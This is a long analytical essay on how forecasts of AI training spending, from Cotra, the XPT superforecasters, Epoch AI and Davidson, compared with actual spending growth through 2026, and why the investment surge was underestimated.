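Hadshar, one of the first to assess the forecasts after GPT-4 came out, called Cotra's $1 billion forecast "a bit too aggressive" and the XPT figure "much too conservative". Hadshar expected both to be wrong, but the XPT figure to be much further off. This was a personal assessment, separate from the institute's comparison. Hadshar had worked with the tournament's organisers since November 2022 and said this was a possible source of bias.

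Hadshar's estimate for 2025 was $650 million, chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" as the midpoint between Cotra's conservative figure and best guess. Grok 4's estimated rental cost of $560 million in 2020 dollars is only 14% lower, although the uncertainty in that cost estimate is much larger than 14%.

Hadshar also expected the superforecasters to be more accurate than Cotra about algorithmic progress, and they were, though both expected much slower progress than later estimates show. Hadshar's assessment looks weakest on the growth of spending after 2025. Hadshar thought Cotra's doubling time was too short and lengthened it to three years, which implies growth of 26% a year, but spending on the largest training run has recently grown by at least 100% a year.

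### Whether Cotra was close on spending growth

Scott Alexander judges Cotra's spending forecast more favourably on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He calls Cotra's growth of 1.4 times a year "pretty close" to the observed 1.7, and blames the late dates mainly on algorithms.

The observed figures come from John Crox, who updated Tom Davidson's 2023 model in 2025, replacing several of its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Davidson's model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, and Alexander applies the comparison to Cotra's model as well.

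The 1.7 leaves out the growing length of training runs, which appears separately as a factor of 1.5 a year. Cotra was forecasting the whole compute cost of a run, and using the same chips for 50% longer costs 50% more. The figure to compare with Cotra's 1.4 is therefore 1.7 × 1.5, or about 2.5 times a year. In Crox's own update, companies also spend about 2.5 times as much on training each year, and Cottier and colleagues measured growth of 2.4 to 2.5 times. Over five years, spending multiplies by almost 6 at 1.4 times a year and by nearly 100 at 2.5 times a year.

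Cotra's model didn't need a separate term for run length, because willingness to spend already included the cost of longer runs. Astral Codex Ten instead calls leaving out run length a reasonable simplification.

#### How much of the error came from spending

The table divides the gap between Cotra's growth rates after 2025 and the observed rates into shares. "Effective compute" is compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so they add up even though the growth rates multiply.

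| | Cotra, growth per year | Observed, growth per year | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending, for runs of a fixed length | 1.4× | 1.7× | 12% |
| Length of runs | included in spending | 1.5× | 27% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.4× | 4% |
| Algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× | 56% |
| Effective compute | 2.4× | 10.7× | |

Algorithms account for more than half the gap, so Astral Codex Ten is right about the largest error. But spending accounts for about two fifths of the gap if it includes longer training runs, and an eighth if it doesn't.

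(The post also gives Cotra's expected growth in effective compute as 3.6 times a year. Her inputs give about 2.4, and 3.6 is the post's figure for the observed growth in compute before algorithms, so the two numbers may have got mixed up.)

Suppose a model needs a million times more effective compute than is available today. At Cotra's rates, reaching that level takes 15.6 years. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress shortens the wait to 8 years, correcting only spending growth shortens it to 9.4, and using all the observed rates shortens it to 5.8. The claim that correcting algorithms alone would have brought the forecast "very close" is therefore somewhat too generous, since 8 years is more than a third longer than 5.8.

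#### The wrong years

The comparison also understates how close Cotra came, because the observed rates mostly describe 2020 to 2025, while her 1.4 describes the years after 2025. For the earlier period, her figures imply growth of about 2.2 times a year if "2025" means the end of the year, which is close to the observed 2.5.

Cotra's forecast of spending growth was close, but it isn't the number used in the comparison. Her starting level was too high, unless some developer never disclosed a training run that cost much more than GPT-3's. Actual spending grew slightly faster than she forecast, which brought it closer to her forecast level by 2025.

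Cotra's forecast growth rate of 1.4 times a year has been tested for less than two years. If the cost of the largest run had kept growing 2.5 times a year from Grok 4, it would have caught up with Cotra's curve around the middle of 2026, at about $1.4 billion in 2020 dollars. No published estimate shows a run that expensive by then. Nesov's guess for the run Anthropic has planned for January 2027 implies a cost of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, which is close to Cotra's figure for 2027 after adjusting for inflation. A forecast that starts too high can stay close to actual costs for a while even if its growth rate is too low.

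Part of the recent growth in spending also came from longer training runs, and that part can't last. If runs kept getting 1.5 times longer each year, a 130-day run in 2024, roughly the length of GPT-4.5's, would grow to a year by early 2027, and its developer would risk finishing with an outdated model. Some XPT teams had made the related argument that experiments lasting more than a few months are unwise and that this limits how much one can cost. If run lengths stop growing and nothing else changes, spending growth falls from 2.5 to 1.7 times a year, much closer to Cotra's rate.

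Crox also assumed a slowdown for financial reasons, with compute growth falling from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* instead extends current trends and finds that the largest models of 2030 would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Comparing these equipment investments with Cotra's forecast requires converting them into the cost of a training run. If a cluster costs $200 billion to $500 billion and lasts four years, a three-month training run on it would cost $12.5 billion to $31 billion, or roughly $10 billion to $25 billion in 2020 dollars. Cotra's curve gives $5.7 billion for 2030.

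## How one cause moves spending, chip supply and compute together in a forecast

A user of Cotra's spreadsheet can change spending, FLOP per dollar or algorithmic progress without changing the other two. But in a boom these inputs tend to change together, because a company that expects large revenue from AI raises its budget, competes with other buyers for chips, and gives chipmakers a reason to expand.

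### From expected revenue to working chips

Higher demand turns into more compute in four steps:

1. A cloud company or AI developer expects customers to pay for AI, and orders chips before the revenue arrives.
2. Nvidia or another chip designer orders more processors, memory and packaging from its suppliers.
3. The suppliers use those orders, and the profits on earlier ones, to pay for new factories and packaging lines.
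4. The new capacity comes into use, and data centres install the extra chips.

The third step is slow. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's technical paper on an economic model, cites a study of 635 chip factories from 1990 to 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. A company that reacted to ChatGPT by starting a factory in early 2023 would have made its first chips between autumn 2024 and spring 2025. Packaging lines take less time, and chipmakers can switch existing factories from other products to AI chips. This helps explain how Nvidia could sell 13 times as many H100s in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier.

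Until the new capacity is ready, buyers compete for a limited number of chips and the price rises. In the invented example below, buyers triple their total budget in the first year, but chipmakers can raise output by only 50%.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total budget | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chips made | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Price of a chip | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

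In year 1, spending has tripled but a dollar buys half as much compute as before, so total compute rises by only 50%. By year 3, supply has caught up and compute has grown as much as spending. The link between spending and FLOP per dollar is therefore negative early in a surge and weakens later. It could become positive if high sales pay for research into better chips.

Even when the world's total chip supply is fixed, a single developer can get enough chips for a much larger training run by outbidding its competitors.

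#### Evidence that scarcity raised prices

Nvidia's profits suggest how far high prices could reduce the number of chips a dollar buys. In the year to January 2026, the company kept 56% of its revenue as profit, and costs and taxes took the other 44%. If it had kept 20% and its costs had stayed the same, its customers would have paid 45% less for the same chips, and a dollar would have bought about 1.8 times as many. Scarcity probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Nvidia dominates the market and would likely keep part of its margin after a shortage ended.

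There is less evidence on the prices buyers paid in 2023, when the shortage began. Epoch AI's chip data assume a single price of $25,000 for an H100 in every quarter from 2022 to 2024, so they can't show whether the price rose. *GATE* uses $30,000 in one calculation and a figure of $40,000 from a 2023 source in another. The clearest sign of scarcity pricing came in early 2026, when the rental price of a GPU-hour rose about 30%.

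Better chips can also hide the effect of a shortage on FLOP per dollar. The H100 was better value than the A100, so FLOP per dollar probably rose in 2023 despite the shortage. It would have risen more if supply had kept up.

### What linked inputs do to a range

Forecasters often combine uncertain inputs by simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If it draws each input independently, a high value for spending doesn't make a high value for any other input more likely.

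Suppose the three inputs are spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress. The logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Each input's 90% range then extends 0.49 orders, or a factor of about three, either side of its median. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum is:

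> Var(a + b + c) = Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(c) + 2 Cov(a, b) + 2 Cov(a, c) + 2 Cov(b, c)

The covariance terms measure how much two inputs move together. A covariance equals the correlation between the inputs times their two standard deviations, so here it is 0.09 times the correlation. If the inputs are independent, the covariances are zero and the variance of the product is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, the covariance terms add another 0.54.

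| Correlation between each pair of inputs | Standard deviation of the product, in orders of magnitude | 90% range, in orders of magnitude | Factor either side of the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.52 | ±0.85 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | ±1.21 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.90 | ±1.48 | 30 |

The median is the same in every row, so a forecaster who wrongly treats the inputs as independent can still get the median right, but will underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. An outcome at least 30 times the median has a 5% chance if the inputs move together, and about one chance in 450 if they are independent. All three inputs land in their top tenth in one simulation in ten if they move in step, compared with one in a thousand if they are drawn separately.

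A training run's compute is spending times FLOP per dollar, so a negative correlation between the two narrows the forecast range for compute. If they are independent, the 90% range is ±0.70 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. With a correlation of −0.5, it shrinks to ±0.49, a factor of three, because high budgets tend to come with expensive chips and the two effects partly cancel. In the extreme case where the total supply of chips is fixed, more spending across all buyers only raises the price, and the world's compute doesn't change.

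The correlations can also offset each other. A boom pays for more researchers and experiments, which should speed up algorithmic progress. If spending correlates at +0.5 with algorithms and −0.5 with FLOP per dollar, the covariance terms sum to zero, and the range is as wide as if the inputs were independent. Once chip supply catches up and the negative correlation disappears, the range widens to ±0.99. A simulation with independent inputs could therefore give a reasonable range for next year but too narrow a range for five years ahead.

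One way to build the common cause into a simulation is to draw the strength of demand first:

> log(input) = usual value + sensitivity × demand + the input's own random variation

Spending and algorithmic progress have positive sensitivities to demand, while FLOP per dollar has a negative one at first. The covariance between two inputs is the product of their sensitivities and the variance of demand. The forecaster has to estimate one sensitivity for each input, and can let it vary by year as new factories open.

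Accounting for correlation between inputs would not have helped the XPT superforecasters with their question about dollars, because correlation affects the range for the product of the inputs. Spending is one of those inputs, and their range for it was already too narrow.

### Fixed values in the biological anchors model

About two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research raised a more basic problem in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. Hobbhahn objected that the halving times for the price of compute and for algorithmic progress were "static point estimates", when they should ideally have been distributions that change over time. Astral Codex Ten quotes a stronger version, in which Hobbhahn calls the model overconfident for this reason.

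Hobbhahn didn't mention spending, but the criticism applies equally to it, since each of Cotra's scenarios uses a single spending curve. Fixed values also can't be correlated, so the user can link spending to chip prices only by changing both by hand.

Hobbhahn's version of the model still used single rates or narrow ranges. Hobbhahn assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, instead of Cotra's 2 to 3.5, and weighted the estimates of that requirement differently. These changes moved the median date from about 2052 to 2036. Hobbhahn then widened the range of dates by judgement to allow for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and things nobody had thought of, which gave a personal median of about 2041.

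A range for spending would have changed Cotra's dates more if it included uncertainty about the growth rate, not just the level. The estimates of the compute that a transformative model needs cover many orders of magnitude. Suppose their standard deviation is 3 orders of magnitude. Adding an independent uncertainty of 0.3 orders about the level of spending raises the total only to 3.01. Uncertainty about growth compounds. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.1 orders, spending is uncertain by 1.5 orders after 15 years, and the total rises to 3.35. The missing range was therefore a fairly small omission for Cotra's overall dates, but it mattered much more for the spending forecast itself.

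### The Direct Approach: a range of growth rates

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from 2023, gives spending a range. Each simulation draws a growth rate and a ceiling, and then applies this rule:

> trend spending next year = trend spending this year × (1 + growth rate)
>
> actual spending = ceiling × (1 − e^(−trend spending ÷ ceiling))

While spending is far below the ceiling, the second line has almost no effect. When the trend reaches the ceiling, actual spending is 63% of the ceiling, and growth slows from there.

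The starting value is $61 million for the largest run of 2023, based on a guess at the cost of GPT-4. The ceiling is a share of world output, with an 80% range of 0.0137% to 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. This is much less certain than Cotra's ceiling, a single figure of 1% of American GDP.

Epoch AI originally estimated an 80% range of 34% to 91% for annual spending growth, based on the trend in the very largest training runs. In October 2023 it changed the range to 146% to 246% because it judged that the trend across all significant runs was a better guide. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what each range implies if spending starts at $61 million.

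| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original growth range | 82–117 | 110–223 |
| Revised growth range | 150–211 | 369–730 |
| Most expensive run, amortised cost | about 195 | about 530 |
| Most expensive run, rental cost | about 390 | about 700 |

The model spreads the price of a chip over its working life, so amortised costs are the fairer comparison. By amortised cost, both outcomes are inside the revised range and well above the original one. At rental prices, the 2024 outcome is above both ranges. The revised version did well, but Epoch AI made it after GPT-4 had come out and Nvidia's sales had jumped.

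The two growth ranges don't overlap. By 2030, a training run costs $5.7 billion at the top of the original range and $33 billion at the bottom of the revised range, before the ceiling takes effect. Each range covered the uncertainty within one historical trend but not the uncertainty about which trend was right, which turned out to be larger.

Hadshar found that replacing the model's original inputs with the XPT superforecasters' figures moved the median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065, and that spending growth had the largest effect of any input. With Epoch AI's revised inputs, which also include faster algorithmic progress, the median is 2029.

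The Direct Approach answers part of Hobbhahn's objection, since its inputs have ranges. But in each simulation, spending grows at a constant rate until the ceiling slows it, so growth can't speed up partway through. The simulation also draws spending growth, algorithmic progress and gains from specialised hardware separately, so a simulated world where budgets triple every year is no more likely to have a chip shortage or rapid algorithmic progress than one where they grow by a third each year.

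### Davidson's model: faster growth after a wake-up

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models the economic process that drives spending. In the model, investment in AI first grows at roughly its existing pace. Once AI can do enough useful work, investors recognize its value and spending grows faster. Growth slows again when budgets or chip production limit it.

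The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a feedback loop. Better AI automates more tasks, which increases its economic impact and attracts investment that pays for still better AI. Automation also speeds up hardware research, which makes compute cheaper. Spending, hardware and software therefore rise together in any simulation where automation goes well, even if nobody specifies a correlation between them.

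Davidson put the wake-up at the point where AI could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, which he guessed would happen around 2034. He based his estimate of how fast investment would grow afterwards on wartime munitions production and the fastest expansions of the semiconductor industry.

Growth in the model's early years was too slow. Before the wake-up, the model's spending grows at close to Cotra's rate of 1.4 times a year, while the actual cost of the largest training run was growing about 2.4 times a year. Total effective compute grew about 2.5 times a year in the original version. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which uses later data, has it growing roughly 12 times a year.

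It is harder to tell whether the wake-up has already happened. The jump in chip purchases in 2023 looks like one, about a decade earlier than Davidson guessed. But in the model, some of the extra money goes into larger training runs, and growth in the cost of the largest run has not clearly sped up.

The model's rule also has a sharp switch that the real economy lacks. Microsoft raised its capex in 2023 while Meta cut its own, so investors did not all respond at once. A gradual change would be more realistic, but it would need more parameters, and there is little evidence for estimating them.

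*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median date of 2045 for AI that could fully automate cognitive labour. The median comes from many simulations with different parameter values, so the date of the wake-up varies among them. An early wake-up brings more investment sooner, which brings capable AI sooner, so very early dates are more likely than they would be with a fixed spending curve.

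### GATE: an investor who looks ahead

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models spending as the choice of an imaginary planner instead of presetting its growth rate. Each year, the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary investment, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software. The planner chooses the division that gives people the most value from consumption over time, counting future consumption for less than present consumption. If AI is going to automate a lot of valuable work, the planner invests before the benefits arrive.

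The starting values include world output of $110 trillion and compute spending of $200 billion a year (range $50 billion to $800 billion). The planner chooses how much of the available compute goes into training, so the size of the largest training run is an output of the model.

GATE includes the scarcity part of the mechanism directly. The faster the world adds compute, the more each unit costs. Let *x* be the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. In the model's equation, the average cost per unit, compared with the cost of expanding very slowly, is:

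> ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

The default values are *a* = 2 years, close to the time it takes to build a chip factory, and χ = 4, which makes costs rise steeply. Adding 10% to the stock in a year raises the unit cost by about a third, adding 50% multiplies it by 3.75, and adding 100% multiplies it by ten.

Actual costs don't seem to rise this steeply. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the stock also loses 30% a year to failures and obsolescence, as GATE assumes, tripling it means adding 2.3 times the existing stock in one year, which would make the unit cost about 53 times as high. Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings, which is only 1.6 times the roughly $32,000 per H100 implied by GATE's baseline. That baseline comes from market prices that include Nvidia's large margin, so it already reflects some scarcity, but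 this can explain only a small part of the gap between 1.6 and 53.

Even with such steep costs, the planner invests far more than any company does. The default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, about fifty times the five hyperscalers' capex for all purposes that year. The planner chooses this much because the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year and AI that could do all their tasks would produce much of that value, so spending half a year's wages to bring full automation forward can be worthwhile.

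Potlogea and Ho tried two changes that should make the planner more cautious:

- They made research less productive, to represent companies that don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. This alone barely changed investment in 2025.
- They also gave the planner a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

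Fifteen percent is still more than $16 trillion. Potlogea and Ho suggest further explanations, including fear of regulation or taxes and doubts about robotics, but say they can't identify the main one. Another possible explanation is that GATE leaves out competing companies. Its planner can use the whole world's output, whereas Alphabet or Oracle has to pay from its own cash or persuade lenders and shareholders to fund it.

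GATE's early years are therefore much further from the record than those of the other two models. Epoch AI calls the immediate jump to 20% of world output unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions. The model is more useful for showing the direction of the effects. If investors became confident that AI would soon automate most work, they would have a reason to spend many times what they do now, and the cost of each chip would rise as they spent more.

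### A forecast with two growth paths

A forecaster can allow for a surge without a full economic model by describing two growth paths and giving each a probability. Suppose there is a 75% chance that spending grows 1.3-fold a year and a 25% chance that it grows 3-fold a year. After three years, spending will have risen either 2.2-fold or 27-fold.

The median is 2.2 because the slow path has more than half the probability, and the 95th percentile is 27 because the fast path has more than 5%. The average is 8.4. Averaging the growth rates first would instead give 1.725 times a year, or a 5.1-fold rise after three years. Neither average is close to either outcome.

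Adding random variation within each path, with a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude after three years, makes the example more realistic. The median rises slightly to 2.5, and the 90% range runs from 1.3 to 36. The range extends much further above the median than below it.

Some XPT teams thought the largest run cost about $10 million in 2022. Starting from that figure, the simple example gives $22 million after three years on the slow path and $270 million on the fast one. The example's median would be lower than the superforecasters' $35 million for the end of 2024, but its 95th percentile would be nearly four times the top of their range. A forecaster could therefore have agreed with them that slow growth was most likely and still published a range that allowed for a surge.

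The forecaster also has to choose which quantity the two paths describe. Between 2022 and 2025, hyperscaler capex grew 2.6-fold, close to the slow path, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly 30-fold, close to the fast one. The cost of the largest training run grew perhaps 8- to 16-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4, between the two paths.

#### Where the probability comes from

The result depends on the probability of the fast path, though not always smoothly:

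| Probability of the fast path | Median | Average | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.7 | 27 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 60% | 27 | 17 | 27 |

Raising the probability of a surge from 4% to 10% makes the 95th percentile 12 times higher. Raising it further doesn't change the 95th percentile, and doesn't change the median until the probability passes 50%. So a forecaster who only wants a sensible 90% range needs to decide whether the chance of a surge is clearly above 5%, which is easier than deciding whether it is 15% or 25%.

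New data can also change the probability quickly. Suppose annual growth varies around its path with a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude. If a forecaster gives the fast path a 25% probability and spending then grows 2.5-fold in a year, Bayes' rule raises that probability to about 64%. But the choice of data matters here too. Total hyperscaler capex fell slightly in 2023, and a forecaster who relied on it would have cut the probability to about 0.2%, just before capex began to rise rapidly. A forecaster who relied on chip sales, which grew sixfold that year, would have raised it sharply.

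The first estimate still needs a justification, which none of the three models provides. The Direct Approach has no fast path that can begin later. Davidson's date for the wake-up was a guess, and Potlogea and Ho chose their 50% chance of limited automation as an illustration. Past technology booms could provide a base rate, but there have been few of them, and people remember the large ones better than the surges that never happened.

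Wachter and Wachter combine investment data with an economic model of rare productivity booms. Investment partly reflects what companies expect, so this kind of work could eventually help forecasters estimate the probability of a surge. It would have been less informative before the AI investment surge, when companies had not yet spent the money. Until there is a better method, a forecaster can publish the paths with and without a surge separately, along with the probability of a surge, so that readers who disagree with that probability can recalculate the range.

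## Whether the surge could have been foreseen in 2022

The XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. A fair test of what the participants could have foreseen therefore excludes anything made public after 31 October, including the cost of GPT-4, even though OpenAI had probably finished training it by then.

### The evidence available at the time

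Much of the public evidence pointed towards larger training runs. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The following year OpenAI released GPT-3, which was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples. OpenAI's researchers had published scaling laws for language models, and GPT-3 followed them well beyond the range of the original measurements. Cotra had pointed out that the large technology companies had plenty of cash. The writer Gwern Branwen noted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that by May 2022 they were also investing heavily in AI chips.

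The economic news was much worse. Technology shares had fallen, Meta and Google were cutting costs, and Branwen thought venture capital was "shutting down for a while". Nvidia's quarterly revenue dropped from $8.3 billion in the spring to $6.7 billion in the summer, according to DIGITIMES (2023). The drop was weak evidence about AI, because over two fifths of Nvidia's spring revenue still came from gaming chips.

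### Why the teams expected low spending

In written summaries quoted by Hadshar, the XPT teams gave several reasons to expect low spending. Some of these reasons were better than the forecasts they supported.

Published training costs appeared to have stopped rising. One team wrote that the cost of training "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure" for several years. Another calculated that the largest run of 2021 would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion if OpenAI's old trend had continued, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Both readings of the published record were reasonable, but it covered only a few models, and developers publish a model months after training it, if at all. The cost of training GPT-4 had probably risen above the plateau before the tournament ended.

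The second team also cited Carey's calculation that if spending kept rising tenfold each year, it would soon exceed any company's budget. That was correct, but Carey put the limit for a company at $20 billion, nearly 600 times the superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million. The calculation ruled out the old trend, but it was no reason to forecast $35 million rather than $350 million.

**Money was getting tighter.** "The days of 'easy money' may be over," one team wrote, citing the cuts at Meta and Google. This was a good short-term forecast of total investment, since hyperscaler capex fell slightly in 2023, but a weak argument about spending on a single training run. The most expensive run of 2024 cost about $320 million in 2020 dollars, or 0.2% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2022. A company can cut its budget and still spend that much on a project it considers important.

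**Developers would run out of data.** In early 2022, DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla language model found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The same XPT team concluded that there would not be enough data to train models with more than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and that developers would therefore use less compute.

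The conclusion depends heavily on how much text exists. Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Chinchilla's rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Combining the two gives:

> compute of an efficient run (FLOP) ≈ 0.3 × (number of tokens)²

Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.7 million at the superforecasters' price for compute. That is less than the $10 million the teams thought developers were already paying. By the same formula, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $43 million. Because the cost rises with the square of the data, a forecaster who underestimated the available text by a factor of three would underestimate the cost of the run by a factor of nine.

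Branwen drew a different lesson from the same paper. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted that models would not grow beyond the 540 billion parameters of Google's PaLM, but that developers would train models of that size on much more data. By the formula, fully training a model as large as PaLM takes 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than outsiders later estimated for GPT-4. Developers have since added text generated by other models, and reinforcement learning produces its own training material, so the supply of human writing limited training less than the team assumed.

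Some forecasters suspected that researchers had been showing off, that companies were spending for status, and that they were "about to come to their senses and stop spending so much money". Cotra had started from a similar observation and concluded that companies would pay a few hundred million dollars for a training run. Nobody could have known in October 2022 which view was right, because AI products earned little. The leading developers' revenue then grew quickly, which gave companies a better reason to spend than status.

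One team expected falling chip prices and better algorithms to offset the cost of training larger models. But the cost of the largest training runs had already been rising while chip prices fell, and developers had used the savings to train bigger models.

**Systems would become modular.** One team thought developers might eventually build AI out of separately trained parts, so that "total spending on AI training might increase a good deal" while each experiment stayed small. Another thought that by 2050 developers would gradually improve long-lived models instead of training each one in a single massive run. Both were partly right by 2026. Most research compute went to experiments rather than final runs, and developers kept training models after release. This has proved the most accurate of the reasons for a low forecast, although the largest single run still cost far more than the teams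 expected.

### The reasons they gave for higher spending

The teams also listed reasons why spending might be much higher:

- AI would create value, and developers would spend some of it on larger projects.
- Companies with "deep pockets and strong incentives" were competing to develop and sell AI.
- A government or group of governments might start a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.
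- AI might speed up the whole economy and remove any practical limit on spending.

The first two describe the surge quite well. Governments have not paid for the largest training runs, and Stargate, despite its White House launch, relies on private money. The fourth was an argument about the distant future, so 2026 is too early to judge it.

The teams therefore raised the right considerations but gave them little weight. The team that wrote about competition also wrote about the end of easy money and the shortage of data. The team that expected AI's growing value to attract more money had a median forecast of $25 million for 2024, below the median for all superforecasters.

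### People who expected more

Branwen argued for much larger models two years before the tournament, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Branwen wrote that models with trillions of parameters could be trained on budgets of $10 million to $100 million, and expected developers to go 100 to 1,000 times beyond GPT-3, but gave no dates. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-4.5 perhaps 800 times as much, so Branwen was right about the scale.

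But Branwen did not foresee the rush. In the 2020 essay, Branwen called it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In May 2022, Branwen expected companies to start treating $10 million training runs as an ordinary expense within two years. That figure is for routine runs, not the largest one, but it is still modest for one of the strongest believers in scaling.

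Andy Jones was bolder in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020). Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. Given those budgets, Jones considered a training run costing $1 billion or more "entirely plausible right now", and feared that GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger within months.

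Jones also looked for things that might prevent this. GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies each attempting something 100 times larger could use up the entire supply. Making hundreds of thousands of chips work together was another possible obstacle.

Nine months later, Jones wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". The money existed, but persuading the people who controlled it was "much harder than I thought". GPT-4 came close to the hundredfold increase about two years after the essay and probably cost less than $100 million. Grok 4, five years after the essay, was the first training run that may have cost $1 billion.

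In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the coming years. In it, the biggest models of 2023 cost "hundreds of millions of dollars to train", take a year and use a significant fraction of Nvidia's output. In 2024 the companies train nothing much larger, and the largest run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Enthusiasm fades that year, then returns in 2026 with a new chip shortage and heavy investment in chip factories.

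In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed these predictions with Kokotajlo and counted the one about training costs as correct. Collier described it as "$100 million-plus", which is easier to meet than "hundreds of millions". GPT-4 probably cost at most a little over $100 million, so Kokotajlo's figure for 2023 was somewhat too high. His figure for 2024 was about five times too low, since OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 that year, and was only twice the compute implied by the superforecasters' median. Kokotajlo accepted that the story was wrong about 2024 and had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. The shortage he had expected to ease that year got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory.

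These forecasts show that, even before ChatGPT, an informed person could expect much larger training runs. But they don't show that such people were reliable, because bold forecasts that came true are easier to remember than those that failed. Jones's essay, for example, got the timing wrong. The forecasts also weren't independent. Kokotajlo told Collier that the story extended trends from Cotra's work, and the original essay assumed slightly less willingness to spend than Cotra did.

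### Criticism with hindsight

Kokotajlo's criticism of the XPT forecasts is a different kind of evidence because it dates from 2023, after the release of GPT-4. Kokotajlo asked whether the forecasters had heard of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. According to Kokotajlo, about half of the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019 was in the form of computing. The top of the superforecasters' range was $70 million for 2024. At their fastest growth rate, it would reach only about $140 million in the early 2030s, little more than a quarter of the computing Microsoft had promised OpenAI, then a small company, in 2019.

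Another commenter replied that the participants had made their forecasts before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's much larger investment of 2023, and before anyone outside OpenAI knew much about GPT-4. The commenter considered the figures low but not ridiculous.

The reply is right about the later events, but the 2019 investment was public. How much that investment should have changed the forecasts depends on how OpenAI would divide the computing among its projects. If OpenAI spent the entire $500 million on one project, Cotra's ratio of a project's cost to the cost of its final training run would leave $50 million to $250 million for that run. A forecaster could therefore have used the deal to justify a range extending well above $70 million, but it gave much less support to a central forecast of $320 million, especially since OpenAI had several projects to pay for.

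Kokotajlo also treated $70 million as the view of the most aggressive forecaster, although about half of the superforecasters had a higher upper limit.

### What the markets missed

Financial analysts have strong incentives to forecast spending correctly and can talk to the companies and their suppliers, but they were also surprised, even after ChatGPT's release.

On 24 May 2023, Nvidia (2023) forecast revenue of $11 billion for its next quarter. Analysts had expected $7.15 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), so the forecast was 54% higher. DIGITIMES reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence called guidance so far above expectations unheard of in the sector. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter just ended was still 13% lower than a year earlier.

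Nvidia's share price had already more than doubled that year, so investors had recognised the direction of the change. But the analysts' sales forecasts were far too low, even for a quarter that had already begun. It is therefore hard to blame the XPT forecasters for not predicting the date of the jump seven months earlier. Their forecast of training costs is easier to criticise, because those costs didn't depend on a sudden jump in Nvidia's sales.

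Forecasts of capex were too low for longer. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the analysts' consensus implied growth of about 20% for the year, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Between those two forecasts, investors worried that the hyperscalers were spending too much. Bloomberg's *Goldman Strategists Say Big Tech’s AI Splurge Worries Investors* (2024) reported in July 2024 that the hyperscalers had spent $357 billion on capex and research and development over the previous year, nearly a quarter of the S&P 500's total.

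The consensus forecast for 2026 rose from $465 billion in autumn 2025 to $527 billion by that December. In August 2026 it was $794 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). If the August forecast is right, the December one was about a third too low.

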